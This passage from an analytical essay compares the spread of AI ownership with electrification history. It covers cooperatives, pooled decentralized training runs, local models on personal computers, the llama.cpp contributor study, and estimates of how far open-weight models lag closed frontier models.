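Small organizations with confidential records are the other promising group. The office in the earlier example paid about $175,000 a year for its own server, when a shared host would have cost $16,000, and used only a fifth of the machine's capacity during working hours. If four such offices owned the server together, perhaps law firms or medical practices, each would pay about $44,000 a year. The extra cost of keeping records away from an outside company would fall from almost $160,000 a year to $28,000, which many more firms could afford.

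The members would have to trust one another, or at least the people they hired to run the server. Some software already helps with the technical side. *Mesh LLM* (McKelvey, 2026) describes a program that combines a group's existing machines and either runs a request on one of them or splits the model among several. Pooling with strangers is less suitable. In BigScience's *Petals*, volunteers each load part of a large model and pass one another's work along, so strangers' computers process every user's requests. It produces up to 6 tokens a second with a 70-billion-weight model.

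But both groups have alternatives. A law firm, for instance, can sign a privacy agreement with Microsoft. An AI cooperative would have to be clearly better than such alternatives, whereas a rural electric cooperative only had to be better than kerosene.

### Borrowing for machines that don't last

Public credit would also help AI cooperatives less than it helped electric ones, because chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. Over a 25-year loan, cutting the interest rate from 6 to 3 percent reduces the monthly payment by 26 percent. Over four years, a reasonable estimate of a chip's life, the same cut reduces it by only 6 percent. Most of the payment on a short loan is principal, which a government can reduce only through grants.

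Repayment would be less certain too, because an AI cooperative, like a public model, would have no captive customers. Members could switch to ChatGPT in an afternoon and leave the remaining members with the debt.

So far, large noncommercial projects have relied on time on public machines and gifts instead of loans. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes training a model with about a trillion weights on shared public machines in Europe, which engineers had thought unfeasible. Marin, an open research project, began training a model with 535 billion weights in September 2026 on computing donated by the family foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive (Open Athena, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, 2026). A gift is cheaper than a loan, but the REA could lend one cooperative's repayments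 to the next, while Marin will have to find another donor.

AI most resembles rural electrification in its standard technology. Free software for running models already exists and works on ordinary rented servers. But nobody does the REA's work of training managers, checking the engineering and writing the legal forms. Scholz and Tortorici want cooperatives to help reclaim AI for the public, but they admit in *Cooperative AI?* that the industry's demand for resources "effectively" bars cooperatives from it. They have more hope for cooperatives that share ownership with public institutions than for those acting alone, and their examples are small, such as cooperative cloud services and crop forecasting.

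An AI cooperative would depend on other developers' open weights for its bulk supply, as Singapore does. The REA dealt with the equivalent risk of depending on suppliers by being ready to finance a power plant. An AI cooperative could make a similar threat only if its members could train a model themselves.

### Training across many owners' machines

Several groups have tried to train AI models by combining computers over the internet. Usually, each machine has its own copy of the model and works on a different part of the data. After every step, the machines exchange the changes they would make to the weights and apply the average. Inside a data center, this exchange takes very little time. Over a home connection that uploads 60 million bits a second, each exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days, and the full training run would take 5,000 years, according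 to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) cut the traffic in two ways. Each participant trained alone for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, before sharing its changes to the model. The software also divided most of those changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each of those took 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position, so a block needed 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send everything at full precision. Sending 146 times less data a thirtieth as often reduced traffic by a factor of about 4,400. Participants kept a record of what they had left out and added it to later rounds. Each exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips were busy about 94 percent of the time.

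Anyone with suitable machines could join, so the project also had to detect cheating. A checking program tested whether a participant's changes improved the model on a small sample of text. If the changes improved it more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, the program treated this as a sign of copying or other cheating and lowered the participant's score. A cryptocurrency network called Bittensor handled the rewards.

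At least 70 participants contributed, and an average round counted contributions from about 17 of them. The finished model has 72 billion weights and scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. That is slightly above the 65.6 percent scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B, which came out almost three years earlier, in 2023.

In theory anyone could join, but most people could not afford to. According to Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, every participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which together rent for about $50 an hour, or $36,000 a month. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, develops a rival method that divides the model, so each machine holds a few layers and passes its results to the next. A participant then needs one chip, at perhaps $1.25 an hour. The machines have to communicate constantly, but compression reduced each message from 140.6 to 2.2 megabytes, and training ran at about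 65 percent of data center speed.

Size alone is a poor measure of how far pooling has come, and Orion-100B is often a misleading example. It has 100 billion weights, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B used. Macrocosmos also rented all 48 chips itself. 0G, another blockchain company, claims the record for DiLoCoX, a system with 107 billion weights, but acknowledges that Covenant produced a model people can download.

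Ordinary people's computers have trained a smaller model. *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained the 8.6-billion-weight Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Like Orion, it divided the model into stages, and owners could join or leave at any time.

### How far behind is pooled training?

Training takes about six calculations per token for each weight the model uses, which gives a common measure for these projects.

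| Model | Whose machines | Calculations | Compared with Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orion-100B | Rented by one company | 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.001 |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 machines, mostly consumer | 3 × 10²² | 0.05 |
| Covenant-72B | At least 70 participants | 5 × 10²³ | 1 |
| Marin, if completed as planned | Donated computing | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public supercomputer | 6 × 10²⁴ | 13 |

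One donor and one small country have each provided several times more compute than the largest completed pooled training run used, but the gap between pooled runs and the frontier is much larger. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled runs used about one-thousandth as much compute as models such as xAI's Grok 4. Covenant-72B, completed three months later, was in the same range as those runs, and frontier developers have added much more compute since.

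Pooled training runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculated that pooled runs would catch up in five and a half years if both trends continued, but doubts they will. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project ever, could have completed a training run about the size of GPT-4's in 100 days. The machines behind Bitcoin cost around $30 billion, enough to build a frontier-scale site, but their owners joined because Bitcoin paid them. Epoch AI therefore thinks pooled networks could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold but are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade.

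Pooling also wastes some of the compute it gathers. When participants share changes only occasionally, going from one participant to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued to 10,000 participants, getting the same result would take six times as many calculations. Different owners' chips also run at different speeds, although *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) notes that even single companies have this problem, because they add new chips without retiring the old ones.

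Better methods won't necessarily spread ownership, because large companies can use them too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how one developer could train a model across several of its own data centers when no single site has enough electricity. Researchers at Google did much of the early work on infrequent sharing. Google can use a technique that lets 70 strangers train a model together to run seven sites as one, with more chips than the strangers have.

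### Who owns a pooled model?

The participants in Covenant-72B don't own it the way farmers own their lines. Its weights are free to download, so someone who contributed $36,000 of computing has no more right to the model than someone who contributed nothing. The contributors' reward came from the network. In a rural cooperative, only members got electricity, which gave people a good reason to pay the $5 to join.

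*Agora* offers a way around this. Each participant holds only one stage of the model, so nobody has all the weights, and anyone who wants to use the model needs the group's cooperation. The paper calls such models "collectively owned" and argues that this could make open training pay for itself. Keeping the weights apart does give the group something to sell, but it doesn't determine who sets the price or whether a person with a hundred graphics cards gets a hundred times the say of a person with one. The REA's model law gave each cooperative member one vote.

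Networks that reward participants also have political trouble. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reports that a governance crisis had shaken Covenant's network by April, when a new plan called for a model with a trillion weights. BlockEden.xyz described the plan as a bet that the system of rewards matters more than the people who built it. Electric cooperatives took almost the opposite approach, relying on local organizers who drove from farm to farm signing up people they knew.

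The widest survey of such projects is *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, by Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen, which the Decentralization Research Center published in October 2026. It draws on 36 interviews and nearly thirty systems, institutions and standards. Vance-Law and Bligen conclude that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated, but that working alternatives exist everywhere else and can be useful without matching the frontier.

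The center has a stake in that conclusion. It promotes decentralization, has published several papers in favor of blockchain policy, and let the builders of three projects, including the Ethereum Foundation, write their own case studies. Its concession about chips and frontier training is more persuasive because the center would have preferred to report otherwise. The claim about everything else is easier to satisfy than it sounds, because a system can work without many people using it, as Red Wing's did in the 1920s with 20 farms on the line.

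## Small-scale production: rooftop solar and AI on personal computers

Towns and cooperatives spread the ownership of electricity among groups who shared generators and wires. Rooftop solar let a single household own a generator, at a time when utilities made nearly all American electricity. A federal law, cheaper panels and generous state rules made this possible. Small-scale production is now possible in AI too, because personal computers can run models that would have been near the frontier a year or so earlier. But AI mostly lacks the rules and prices that helped rooftop solar.

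### A law that made utilities buy

In 1978, Congress passed the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act (PURPA), which required utilities to buy power from small plants that ran on renewable sources and from plants of any size that put their waste heat to use. Utilities had to pay their "avoided cost", meaning what they would otherwise have spent to generate the power or buy it elsewhere. A utility that would have spent 6 cents on its next kilowatt-hour had to pay an independent producer 6 cents for it.

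The timing helped, because bigger plants had stopped producing cheaper power and high interest rates made them expensive to build. ILSR's *Democratizing the Electric System* (2001), an article from a group that campaigns for local ownership, reports that a nuclear plant could cost $2 billion and take ten years to build, while the new producers spent $50 million to $100 million on plants that were running within a year. It adds that by 1990, companies other than utilities owned most of the capacity the country was adding.

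ILSR credits PURPA with abolishing the utilities' monopoly on generation. In most places, though, utilities kept their monopoly on selling to customers, and $50 million was more than most households could afford. The law required utilities to deal with small producers, but homeowners joined in only when equipment became cheaper and they could get better prices for their power.

### Panels and net metering

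Unlike a steam turbine, a solar panel can be as efficient on a single roof as in a large field. In 2001, however, ILSR was at least as hopeful about miniature gas turbines as about rooftop solar. It reported that one manufacturer, Capstone, had shipped its thousandth turbine in November 2000. Capstone filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Rooftop panels, which ILSR cited on several hundred homes in Sacramento, are now on millions of American houses.

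Solar panels cost more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, in today's money, and around 30 cents by the early 2020s. The price fell by roughly a fifth each time the world's cumulative production doubled. Homeowners therefore paid less because of other buyers' orders, including those from the solar farms that compete with them.

Under net metering, when a house makes more power than it uses, the surplus flows into the grid and the utility credits it against what the house takes back later, usually at the full retail price. About 30 states had net metering laws by 2001, according to ILSR. Net metering is much more generous than avoided cost. A utility that could buy a kilowatt-hour wholesale for 5 cents might have to credit a homeowner 16 cents for it, because the retail price also covers the wires.

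Most owners stay connected to the grid because their panels produce the most at midday and nothing at night. ILSR cites an MIT study from the early 1980s that found a solar house did best by exporting half the electricity it generated and importing half the electricity it used. A house that left the grid would need a backup generator or enough batteries for a run of dark winter days, and that equipment would be idle for most of the year. The grid lets the house pool its supply and demand with other users', as the factory and the theater did in the earlier example.

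Small-scale solar produced about 2 percent of American electricity in 2024, according to the federal Energy Information Administration. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in its surveys that a typical home system cost about $4.20 per watt in 2023, compared with a little over $1 for a large solar farm. Much of the difference comes from the costs of sales, permits and labor, which a solar farm can spread over thousands of panels.

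Rooftop solar only had to cost less than electricity delivered to the house, so it spread even though it wasn't the cheapest way to make electricity.

Many households also don't own the panels on their roofs. Leasing companies and other outside investors owned around 60 percent of new home systems in 2012 and roughly a quarter in the early 2020s. Their share has probably risen since, because Congress ended the 30 percent tax credit for homeowners after 2025 but let leasing companies claim theirs for longer.

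### When California cut the credits

In December 2022, California's regulators voted to cut the credit new solar customers receive for exported electricity, starting in April 2023. The credit fell from about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the retail price, to an average of around 8 cents, close to the utilities' avoided cost. For example, a $29,000 system might make 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, half of which the household exports.

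| | Credit of 30 cents | Credit of 8 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Saved on power used at home | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Earned on exported power | $1,500 | $400 |
| Total per year | $3,000 | $1,900 |
| Years to recover the cost | 10 | 15 |

The state's solar trade association reported that sales fell by about 80 percent in the months after the change. That figure exaggerates the effect, because households had rushed to apply under the old terms instead of buying later. Interest rates were also rising, which hurt home solar in other states. But California's installations were still well below their earlier level in 2024, when the rush could no longer explain the drop.

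The share of new household solar systems with a battery rose from about a tenth to more than half, because a kilowatt-hour stored for the evening was worth 30 cents instead of 8. Households that already had panels kept the old terms for 20 years, so few had reason to remove their panels.

The regulators had a fair argument that a household whose exports cancelled out its imports paid little toward the wires it used every night, so its neighbors paid more. Supporters of rooftop solar dispute how large this transfer was. Either way, much of California's boom depended on a price that the state set and could lower, rather than on cheap panels alone.

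### What one machine can run in 2026

The AI equivalent of a rooftop panel is an open-weight model running on its user's own computer. Apple's most expensive laptop has had 128 gigabytes of memory since late 2023, so it is convenient for measuring progress. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) identified the best model this laptop could run at 5 tokens a second or faster. It used the Intelligence Index, a score out of 100 that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. The best score rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The leading closed models had reached 57 by April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026).

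Faster hardware explains little of the rise. The model that scored 47, DeepSeek V4 Flash, has 284 billion weights and would fill about 568 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. A programmer compressed it to 80.8 gigabytes, an average of 2.3 bits per weight, by rounding most of the weights coarsely and storing the most sensitive ones more precisely. The model also uses only 13 billion weights for each token, so a laptop can read them fast enough to run it.

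The score slightly overstates performance on a laptop because Artificial Analysis tested the uncompressed model. A version with 4 bits per weight typically loses 1 to 3 points, and coarser compression loses more. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* also describes the rise as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, which makes little sense on this scale because the score would pass 100 by May 2027 at that rate.

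Smaller models have improved even faster. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion weights, scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It tied with OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.6 Luna and came within a point of two open-weight models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion weights. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, called it "truly astonishing". At 4 bits per weight, a model this size takes up about 15 gigabytes, so it fits on a single graphics card.

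| Machine | Price | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair V20C computer | $4,000 | Qwen 3.8 27B | 52 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 graphics card | from $6,599, without a computer | Qwen 3.8 27B | 52 |
| MacBook Pro with 128 GB | $6,699 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |
| Server with eight RTX PRO 6000 cards | nearly $70,000 for the cards at 2025 prices | GLM-5.2 | 53 |

The laptop can also run Qwen 3.8. The server in the last row is one of two machines that a talk published by AI Engineer (2026) recommends for GLM-5.2. That model needs several hundred gigabytes of memory even when compressed.

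On these scores, a server that costs more than ten times as much lets its owner run a model that scores one point higher. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the organization behind Firefox, found a much larger difference in September. It put the best model for one server 10 points behind the leading closed model and the best model for one GPU 23 points behind. If Mozilla's server model was GLM-5.2, the leading model scored 63 and the single-GPU model about 40, which is close to what small models scored in April. Mozilla may have missed Qwen 3.8, released only weeks earlier. Including it would reduce the single-GPU gap to about 11 points.

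### How far behind, and at what

In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card matched the closed frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a Qwen model with about 30 billion weights scored 53 on an older version of the Intelligence Index in July 2025, a little under eight months after OpenAI's o1 had scored 52. In blind comparisons by users, however, the Qwen model ranked slightly below o1. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

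More recent results fit that range. In April 2026, a 27-billion-weight Qwen model matched GPT-5 on its medium setting, eight months after GPT-5's release. GPT-5 scored higher when it reasoned for longer, so the lag behind OpenAI's best was more than eight months. Epoch AI's four-month average lag covers open-weight models of any size, so a model that fits on one server should match a frontier model between four months and a year after the frontier model's release.

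Small models are weakest at remembering facts, because a model with fewer weights can store less. Artificial Analysis runs a factual test in which wrong answers lose points, so a score of zero means as many right answers as wrong. GPT-5 scored −10 and the equally ranked Qwen model scored −42, though the Qwen model did better at agent tasks, by 55 to 46. It may therefore summarise a contract very well but confidently make up an answer about an obscure medieval king.

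The ranking also depends on the test. The two models tied in August, but on a later version of the index, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna* gives Luna 37 and Qwen 34.

Home users also have to wait longer. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) reports tests in which the Corsair produced 19.8 tokens a second for one user. A 500-token reply takes 25 seconds at that speed, but these models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning first. The Qwen model that Artificial Analysis tested in April wrote 98 million tokens during the index's benchmarks, which would take the Corsair 57 days for one user.

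### Graphics cards are getting more expensive

A household that bought solar panels in 2015 could have bought better ones for less in 2020, but graphics cards have become more expensive. In Epoch AI's 2025 comparison, the RTX 5090 cost under $2,500. By mid-November 2026, the cheapest one at a large American retailer cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that prices across the market had risen 35 percent in three months.

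Large buyers made solar panels cheaper for households because manufacturers expanded to meet their orders. But data centers are currently making graphics cards more expensive for households, because they compete for scarce memory chips. More factories could end the shortage. For now, the Corsair costs as much as 20 months of ChatGPT's $200-a-month subscription, or more than 16 years of the $20 one.

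Better software partly makes up for this. A solar panel loses about half a percent of its output each year, whereas a laptop bought in late 2023 can run far better models now than it could then. The owner paid nothing for the improvement, but it will continue only as long as developers keep publishing new models.

### The llama.cpp study

Home users depend on other people for the software that runs the models as well as for the models themselves. The free program llama.cpp loads a model's weights and does its calculations on almost any computer, and popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio rely on it. Georgi Gerganov started llama.cpp in March 2023 to run a Meta model on an ordinary processor, without an expensive Nvidia card.

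In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) examined the 7,681 changes the project accepted over its first three years. They sorted the changes by the part of the program affected and, where possible, by the contributor's employer. They also read company announcements, blogs and the project's discussions to work out why each company took part. They conclude that running models at home lets more people take part in AI but leaves much of the control with chip companies, the project's core maintainers and the website that distributes most open models.

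Individuals made about 65 percent of the changes at first but only about 30 percent by 2026. In February 2026, Gerganov and his team became employees of Hugging Face, which owns that website. The company had already helped build features that download models from its site and convert them for local use. Meanwhile, Nvidia's engineers were making about half the changes to Vulkan, the part of the program meant to work on any company's graphics chips. One of their additions uses a feature that only Nvidia's chips have.

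The companies that publish models do little of this work. Among the 69 model families with at least five changes, the typical developer made none of the changes for its own models. Volunteers and the core team did most of the work. A new model can therefore be free to download but hard to run at home until someone else adapts it. Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers also suggests that running open models is a bigger obstacle than their quality. Twenty-seven percent named the cost of computing as a challenge and 23 percent named the difficulty of deployment, while 17 percent said the models weren't good enough.

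The study is persuasive about dependence but less so about control. The program's licence lets anyone copy it and continue without Hugging Face, and nobody can switch off a copy that already works. If Hugging Face began to favor some models unfairly, users could move to such a copy, though they would lose time and convenience. When Cleveland's private utility refused to connect the city's plant, the city had no such option. Counting changes to the code is also a better measure of effort than of control. Nvidia's engineers did only a small part of the work on the code for Nvidia's chips, and the most active contributor was a researcher in Karlsruhe working independently.

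Lee and colleagues propose sustained public funding for this kind of software. That would resemble what the Rural Electrification Administration did when it gave cooperatives standard designs for their lines, and it would cost far less than training a model.

### Local AI saves no wires

A rooftop panel saves its owner some of the cost of delivering electricity, which can exceed the cost of generating it. ILSR describes a police station in New York's Central Park where the city installed a fuel cell because better power lines would have cost $1.2 million. Delivering a chatbot's reply costs almost nothing, so running AI on a home computer offers no comparable saving. The home computer has to compete on the cost of producing the reply, which data centers keep low by processing many requests together.

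Some users are exceptions because they have no connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. These farmers are the closest match to the police station.

Local users also rarely sell their spare capacity. If the Corsair is idle for 16 hours a day, it could produce about 1.1 million tokens in that time, worth $1.14 at $1 per million. Even selling every token for four years would recover only about 40 percent of the purchase price, before paying for electricity. A utility can accept power from any roof because kilowatt-hours are interchangeable, but token buyers would have to send their text to a stranger's computer and trust that it was running the right model.

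No equivalent of PURPA requires anyone to buy those tokens, and it's hard to see whom such a law would apply to, whereas the utilities had to buy power because they controlled the only wires. Local AI therefore lacks the export income that made solar panels profitable on many Californian roofs, so its owners can't lose that income when a regulator changes the rules.

People may buy the machine for independence instead. ILSR describes a bank in Omaha that paid more for its own power because an outage in its data center could cost it $5 million to $7 million an hour. AI customers also have some reason to want independence, because no provider can cut how much they use a model on their own computer. In 2026, OpenAI halved the usage included in its $200 subscription without lowering the price.

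### The computer utility of the 1960s

For people who expect AI to move into the home, the 1960s computer utility, which lost to machines people owned, is a better precedent than solar panels. In 1961 the computer scientist John McCarthy predicted that computing might one day "be organized as a public utility". Customers would share a large machine by telephone line and pay for the capacity they used, much as Altman imagines people buying intelligence on a meter. Novaknown's *Rented AI Is the 1960s Computer Utility, and Your Laptop Wins* (2026) argues that rented AI will lose in the same way.

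MIT, Bell Labs and General Electric began building a prototype called Multics in 1965. Bell Labs left in 1969, General Electric sold its computer business the next year, and the last Multics machine shut down in 2000. Meanwhile, companies bought minicomputers, which were cheap enough for a single firm or department to own.

Although Multics failed, commercial time-sharing companies did good business through the 1970s. Personal computers then took much of that business. VisiCalc, a spreadsheet program released in 1979, let an accountant with an Apple II do calculations that had previously required rented computer time. Personal computers were much less powerful than the shared machines, but they were good enough for common office work and cost less each year. They also responded immediately, while a telephone line to a shared machine might carry only 30 characters a second.

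Local AI now meets the first of those conditions for many tasks. It doesn't meet the others, because hardware prices are rising and a data center usually answers faster than a home computer.

Novaknown also argues that renting AI is cheap only because investors pay for it. OpenAI lost $9.3 billion on $5.7 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. By Novaknown's account, though, serving customers cost only about $3.5 billion, and the rest of the spending went mainly to research, training and staff. If the investors left, OpenAI could cut research before it had to raise prices. That October, it halved the price of two models for software developers. Investors may well be subsidizing heavy users on flat subscriptions, but probably not customers who pay by the token.

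Personal computers spread the ownership of devices to billions of people, but much of computing later moved back to machines owned by large companies. Amazon began renting servers by the hour in 2006, and many companies that had their own machines went back to renting. Fast networks had removed the delay in using distant machines, and the cloud companies kept their servers busier than most customers could keep their own. People kept their laptops and phones, but their email, photographs and documents increasingly passed through machines that the hyperscalers own.

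AI could easily divide along the same lines. A person might use a local model to edit letters or search private files, and rent a frontier model for a week of programming. The outcome depends on how quickly ordinary tasks stop benefiting from a better model. VisiCalc did an accountant's sums correctly, so a larger computer could not have improved them, but a better AI model can still find mistakes in a contract that a weaker one misses.

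### Isolated plants return

AI companies have begun to generate their own power. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators with a capacity of 1.7 gigawatts. By comparison, all the central stations in the United States had a combined capacity of about 2.7 gigawatts in 1907. Elon Musk's xAI already runs gas turbines near Memphis and faces two lawsuits, one alleging that it lacked permits for them and another over noise and vibration.

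A data center runs day and night, so like a large factory, it gains relatively little from pooling its demand with other customers. But factory owners in 1902 often generated their own power because it was cheaper, whereas AI companies do it mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Anthropic's generators cost about $2 billion per gigawatt, which adds only about 5 percent to the $38 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the data center itself. A company would lose far more if its chips sat idle for a year.

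In 1902, thousands of separate businesses owned the country's 50,000 isolated plants. The new isolated plants belong to a few companies that already own frontier models, and they make those companies less dependent on utilities.

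## Copying: how far open-weight models lag and what the lag is worth

If a factory uses a kilowatt-hour of electricity, the hotel next door can't use it, and a power plant has to burn more coal to supply them both. A company that wanted to compete with Samuel Insull also needed its own turbines. A trained model's weights are a file, so one person can copy them without leaving less for anyone else. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 671 gigabytes. Downloading it at a billion bits a second takes about an hour and a half and costs almost nothing.

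If the developers of the best models published them, ownership of frontier AI would spread within days. They don't, so the models people can copy are only as capable as somewhat older frontier models. The argument for concentration holds only if these copies remain poor substitutes in the uses that people pay most for. That depends on how far behind they are and what customers lose as a result.

### Counting the days

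Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated it from an Artificial Analysis index meant for comparing models over several years. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

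The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. If a new one appeared every 120 days, each 60 days behind on release, the lag would climb from 60 to 180 days, drop back to 60 and average 120. The lag on the day of release is therefore shorter than the average lag. Raschka's release-day figures show no obvious trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026.

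Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the results and counted the open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. When it instead required the open-weight model's main score to be higher, the average lag was six months.

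Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model, shows why the choice matters. In April 2026 it scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, passing a leading model from eight months earlier (OpenAI's GPT-5, at 150.0) but not one from five months earlier (Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5). But its true score could plausibly have been anywhere from 148 to 159, so it may have equaled much more recent models.

The size of the gap provides another check on the four-month figure. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, and the closed frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months. Four months is therefore a generous estimate for open-weight models, which probably need closer to six or seven months to do equally well.

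In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag of open-weight models since January 2023 at three months, or about 7 points. The increase to four months doesn't show that closed developers are pulling away, because the range for the later gap was 7 to 11 points.

### Why some tests show longer lags

Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see, than on public ones. Their developers may be working harder to raise public scores. Across 17 benchmarks, the lag in 2026 was roughly four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Part of the difference may come from how people run the tests. Testers often send private questions to other hosts so that Chinese developers don't see them, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score.

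Cybersecurity tests also tend to show longer lags. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026, tested models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on these as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this result weaker evidence, because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks and a model can stall through bad planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so only the four-month lag on the short tasks is clearly an improvement.

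The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a similar lag of 5.7 months, which Lyptus Research calculated from 291 tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

A single benchmark can be misleading about how far an open-weight model lags. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and beat the closed models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But in October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the same model six to seven months behind on a combination of cyber tests.

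In some kinds of work, open-weight models hardly lag. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a ranking of website-building code based on developers' blind votes. But on a test of professional knowledge work, it was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5, which means that Fable 5's work should win about 63 percent of comparisons between the two. Open-weight models are also much weaker at finding several facts in very long documents. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 41 percent on one such test, compared with 89 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

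| Measurement | Date | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, average for 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
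| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General index, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | General index, best American open-weight model | 177 days |

The lag that matters to a buyer depends on which open-weight models it is willing to run. The best are three months behind the frontier, but a company that refuses to run Chinese models is about six months behind.

### Models that developers keep to themselves

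All these figures compare models the public can use. Suppose OpenAI finishes a model in January and uses it privately before releasing it in April, and an open-weight model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but OpenAI was seven months ahead. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn about this bias. Epoch AI notes that leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Outsiders can't correct for the bias because they seldom know when a developer finished a model.

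Open-weight developers also delay releases, which offsets some of the bias. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 but planned to publish its weights only at the end of the month. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners.

The public lag is still the right measure for most customers, because they can't buy unreleased models. The private lead matters more for predicting who will build the next frontier model, because a developer can use an unreleased model for its own research.

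### A simple model of what a lag is worth

Suppose each task has a capability threshold, the lowest score at which a model can do it well enough. If the best open-weight model meets the threshold, customers can choose among many hosts, and competition keeps the price close to the cost of inference. If only closed models meet it, customers have to buy from a closed developer, which can charge more.

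Mozilla's calculations show roughly where that range lies. METR, a research group, rates a model by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, reached about 12 hours. Mozilla estimated that closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight models could, equivalent to a lag of about 4.4 months. That puts the open-weight limit at around seven hours. By this measure, customers needed a closed model mainly for tasks of seven to 12 hours.

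But the range keeps moving. Let V(t) be the value of all the tasks that frontier models can do at time t, and let L be the lag in years. Open-weight models can do what the frontier could do L years earlier, so the share of the value that requires a frontier model is

1 − V(t − L) / V(t).

If V is multiplied by G every year, this share is 1 − G^(−L).

| Yearly growth in the value of tasks AI can do | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 9-month lag |
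|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 16% | 29% | 41% |
| 3-fold | 24% | 42% | 56% |
| 10-fold | 44% | 68% | 82% |

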